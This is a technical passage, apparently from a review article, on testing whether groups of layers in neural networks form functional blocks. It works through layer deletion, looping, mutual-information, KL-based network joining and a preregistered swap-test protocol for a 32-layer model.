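Sun and colleagues altered groups of layers that widened outwards from the centre of the network, so their experiment doesn't locate the edges of the middle block precisely. In a separate test, they skipped or swapped single layers. This gives better evidence of where the edges are, because damage was high only near the two ends of the network, roughly where similarity also changed.

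Dorszewski and colleagues deleted layers from speech models in which they had found two blocks. When they started from either end, performance usually fell to chance once a whole block was gone, although the larger wavLM model failed after losing half of its first block. By choosing the layers better, they could delete 25–42% of them and keep 95% of the original performance, but parts of both blocks had to remain.

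If deleting either block harms the model, that suggests both blocks matter, but deleting a block also removes many consecutive layers. A fairer test would delete the same number of layers across the boundary. If layers 9 to 12 form the late block, the researcher could compare deleting all four with deleting layers 7 to 10, which takes two from each block. These two groups are still at different depths, so deleting other groups of four would be a useful comparison too.

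An experiment by Dorszewski and colleagues also counts against the boundary. They replaced the whole stack with either two new layers, each trained to imitate one block, or a single new layer, and the two versions performed about equally well. The task therefore doesn't require two separate stages, though the original network may still use them.

### Repeating layers

Repeating layers can show whether a group of them works as a unit. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) compares two ways of reusing layers 9 to 17 of a 28-layer model. Running the whole group repeatedly improved accuracy on longer reasoning problems by 8.7 percentage points, while repeating each layer before moving to the next improved it by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. The sequence of layers seems to matter, not just the extra computation.

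The exact edges of the middle group matter much less. Looping only layers 10 to 16 gave a gain of 8.6 points. Final accuracy was 0.5 points lower than with the larger group, but the interval for that difference ran from 1.3 points worse to 0.4 better. The experiment supports the existence of a useful middle group but can't distinguish a boundary between layers 8 and 9 from one between layers 9 and 10.

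Other experiments also favour the middle layers but don't find boundaries. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) divides a 24-layer network into six groups of four. The best groups to repeat were usually layers 8 to 11 and 12 to 15, but the edges of the groups were fixed in advance. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest gains from repeating a chosen range of layers without retraining the model.

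Whether repeating layers helps, and which layers are best to repeat, varies between models. In *CircuitProbe* (2026), duplicating layers improved models with fewer than 3 billion parameters by 0.4 to 10 percentage points but harmed models with 7 billion or more. The tests had 250 questions, so the smallest gain was a single question. Earlier work had reported gains in larger models from repeating layers 7 to 9 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and layers 12 to 14 in the 24-billion-parameter Devstral.

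The best order of layers may vary between questions. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) searched for a separate order for each test question, skipping some layers and repeating others. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) notes that this search used the correct answer, which makes success partly a matter of luck. If 20 altered networks guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. The selected orders need testing on new questions before they can count as evidence for any boundary.

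### Mutual information beside layer ablation

Nepal and colleagues compared an information measure with the effects of removing layers, which is rarely done. They zeroed each layer of their Qwen and Llama models in turn and tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of trivia questions.

Layer 23 was critical for mathematics in Qwen, as were layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing a critical layer reduced mathematics accuracy by 60–80%, while the largest drops on trivia were 10–30%. The altered models could still write fluently. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly calculated a reading speed of 0.4 pages a minute, but then calculated 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300.

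For the information measure, they used k-means to sort the tokens of a long prompt into 50 clusters, separately at each layer. They compared each layer's clusters, D, with those of the first layer, C:

NMI(C,D) = I(C;D) / [(H(C) + H(D)) / 2]

Normalised mutual information (NMI) is 1 if the layers group the tokens identically and 0 if the groupings are unrelated. On the mathematics prompt, NMI dropped around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, and the critical layers fell inside these ranges.

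The match is encouraging but not precise. A randomly chosen layer of the 28-layer Qwen would fall in its range 21% of the time. Two random layers of the 32-layer Llama would both fall in its range only 3% of the time. However, Nepal and colleagues chose the ranges by eye from a curve. They also used one prompt per task, made of 14 mathematics problems or 20 trivia questions, and call the analysis exploratory.

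On the trivia prompt, NMI stayed nearly flat. Nepal and colleagues suggest that this prompt contains fewer kinds of token, so the contrast could come from the texts rather than how the model handles the tasks. Running the analysis on many prompts with the same mix of numbers, symbols and words would help separate these explanations.

Even a perfect match between the NMI and ablation results wouldn't show that the layers form blocks. NMI compares every layer with the first one, so it doesn't show which later layers resemble each other. Ablation identifies essential layers, which could be in the middle of a block.

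### Choosing where to join networks

KL divergence can help to predict where two networks will work together, if it compares their predictions instead of their raw activations. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, join a small image classifier to a larger one to get a network of intermediate size and accuracy. After each layer, they train a linear probe to predict the class of the image. They then score a connection from layer *i* of the small network f to layer *j* of the large network g:

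score(i,j) = D(Pᵢᶠ‖Pⱼᵍ) / D(Pⱼᵍ‖Pⱼ₊₁ᵍ)

Each P is a probe's predicted distribution over classes, and both divergences are averaged over images. Lower scores are better. The numerator measures how much the two layers' predictions differ. The denominator measures how much the next layer of the large network changes the predictions. Sanyal and colleagues include it because they argue that a layer that makes large changes can better absorb a mismatch.

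For example, a connection with a mismatch of 0.2 nats scores 0.5 if the next layer changes the predictions by 0.4 nats. A connection with a mismatch of 0.1 nats scores 2 if the next layer changes them by 0.05 nats. The method selects the first connection, which has the lower score despite its larger mismatch. It therefore tends to join networks just before a jump in KL.

Sanyal and colleagues compared the connections chosen by KL and CKA with a set that had worked well for two Swin vision transformers. KL matched 88.9% of them and CKA only 5.5%, which would fit 16 and 1 out of 18. The reference set came from a rule of thumb rather than a search of all possible connections, so it may not contain the best ones. Results from the final networks are better evidence. On a combined measure of accuracy and amount of computation, KLAS scored 0.895, an earlier rule 0.835 and CKA 0.812.

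Joining the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 produced a 1.4-billion-parameter model that scored 0.593 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers. A simpler joining rule produced a 1.6-billion-parameter model that scored 0.576.

All these results come after fine-tuning, which lasted 50 epochs for the image models and ten for Llama. Training can repair a poor connection between layers, so success doesn't show that the layers were compatible beforehand. Sanyal and colleagues also measure KL between probe predictions for the same input. This avoids many of the scale problems of KL between raw activations, so their results don't support boundaries found using raw activations.

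A similar experiment could test a boundary within one model. The researcher would freeze the network and train only a linear map that skips three layers. If the boundary is functional, the map should work less well when it crosses the boundary than when it skips three layers within a block.

### A protocol for one boundary in a 32-layer model

Suppose a study proposes a boundary between layers 16 and 17, with layers numbered from 1 to 32. The researcher collects 20,000 documents, takes one 256-token passage from each, and writes down the settings and thresholds below before looking at the results. The thresholds are judgements, but fixing them in advance prevents the researcher from adjusting them so that the boundary passes.

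1. **Calibrate.** Test the estimator on synthetic data with 10,000 samples and 50 dimensions per layer, the size of each half of the data. Report the true and estimated MI, and the ceiling, which is 8.3 nats for the first version of KSG with *k* = 3. If most real estimates fall on the flat part of the curve, stop or choose another estimator.
2. **Find the boundary.** Use half of the documents to locate the largest drop beyond a smooth curve. Continue only if it is at 16→17.
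3. **Test it on the other half.** Report the size of the extra drop and how often simulated smooth networks produce one as large, repeating the search each time. Require this to happen in fewer than 5% of simulations.
4. **Vary the settings.** Run 16 analyses with *k* = 3 or 10, 20 or 50 components, last-token or averaged states, and outliers kept or removed. Report the position of the boundary in each. Require it to be within one layer of 16→17 in at least 12 analyses, including all eight without outliers.
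5. **Check an untrained copy.** Repeat the search on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Reject the boundary as a learned feature if it also passes there.
6. **Swap layers.** Use 1,000 documents from the second half and measure the average KL divergence between the original and altered next-token predictions. Cap the KL for any single token at 20 nats, so that one infinite value can't decide the result.

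The swaps use these pairs:

| Distance | Across the boundary | Within a block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16–17 | 15–16, 17–18 |
| 2 | 15–17, 16–18 | 13–15, 14–16, 17–19, 18–20 |
| 3 | 14–17, 15–18, 16–19 | 11–14, 12–15, 13–16, 17–20, 18–21, 19–22 |

At each distance, both groups have the same average depth, so a steady rise or fall in damage with depth cancels out. The researcher divides the average damage across the boundary by the average damage within blocks, then takes the geometric mean of the three ratios. An invented result might look like this:

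| Distance | Damage within a block (nats) | Damage across the boundary (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 1.5 |

The combined ratio is 1.53, so swaps across the boundary do about 53% more damage. The researcher resamples the documents to get a 95% interval, then calculates the same ratio for every transition from 8→9 to 24→25. This range excludes swaps involving the first two or last two layers. The test requires 66 different swaps and processes about 17 million tokens, with no training.

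The decision rule has three outcomes:

- **Functional boundary.** The boundary passes steps 1 to 5, the whole interval for the swap ratio is above 1.25, and no other transition has a higher ratio. If a neighbouring transition has the highest ratio instead, the claim becomes a change near layer 16, without an exact position.
- **Statistical boundary only.** The boundary passes steps 1 to 5 but fails the swap test. The researcher can report a change in the activations but shouldn't call the two sides stages of processing.
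- **No supported boundary.** The boundary fails any of steps 1 to 5. A high swap ratio may still justify a new study, with new documents and a boundary chosen from the swaps.

In the invented example, an interval from 1.38 to 1.69 and a highest ratio of 1.20 elsewhere would support a functional boundary at 16→17. If the ratio at 12→13 were 1.70, that boundary would fail the swap test, even with the same interval.
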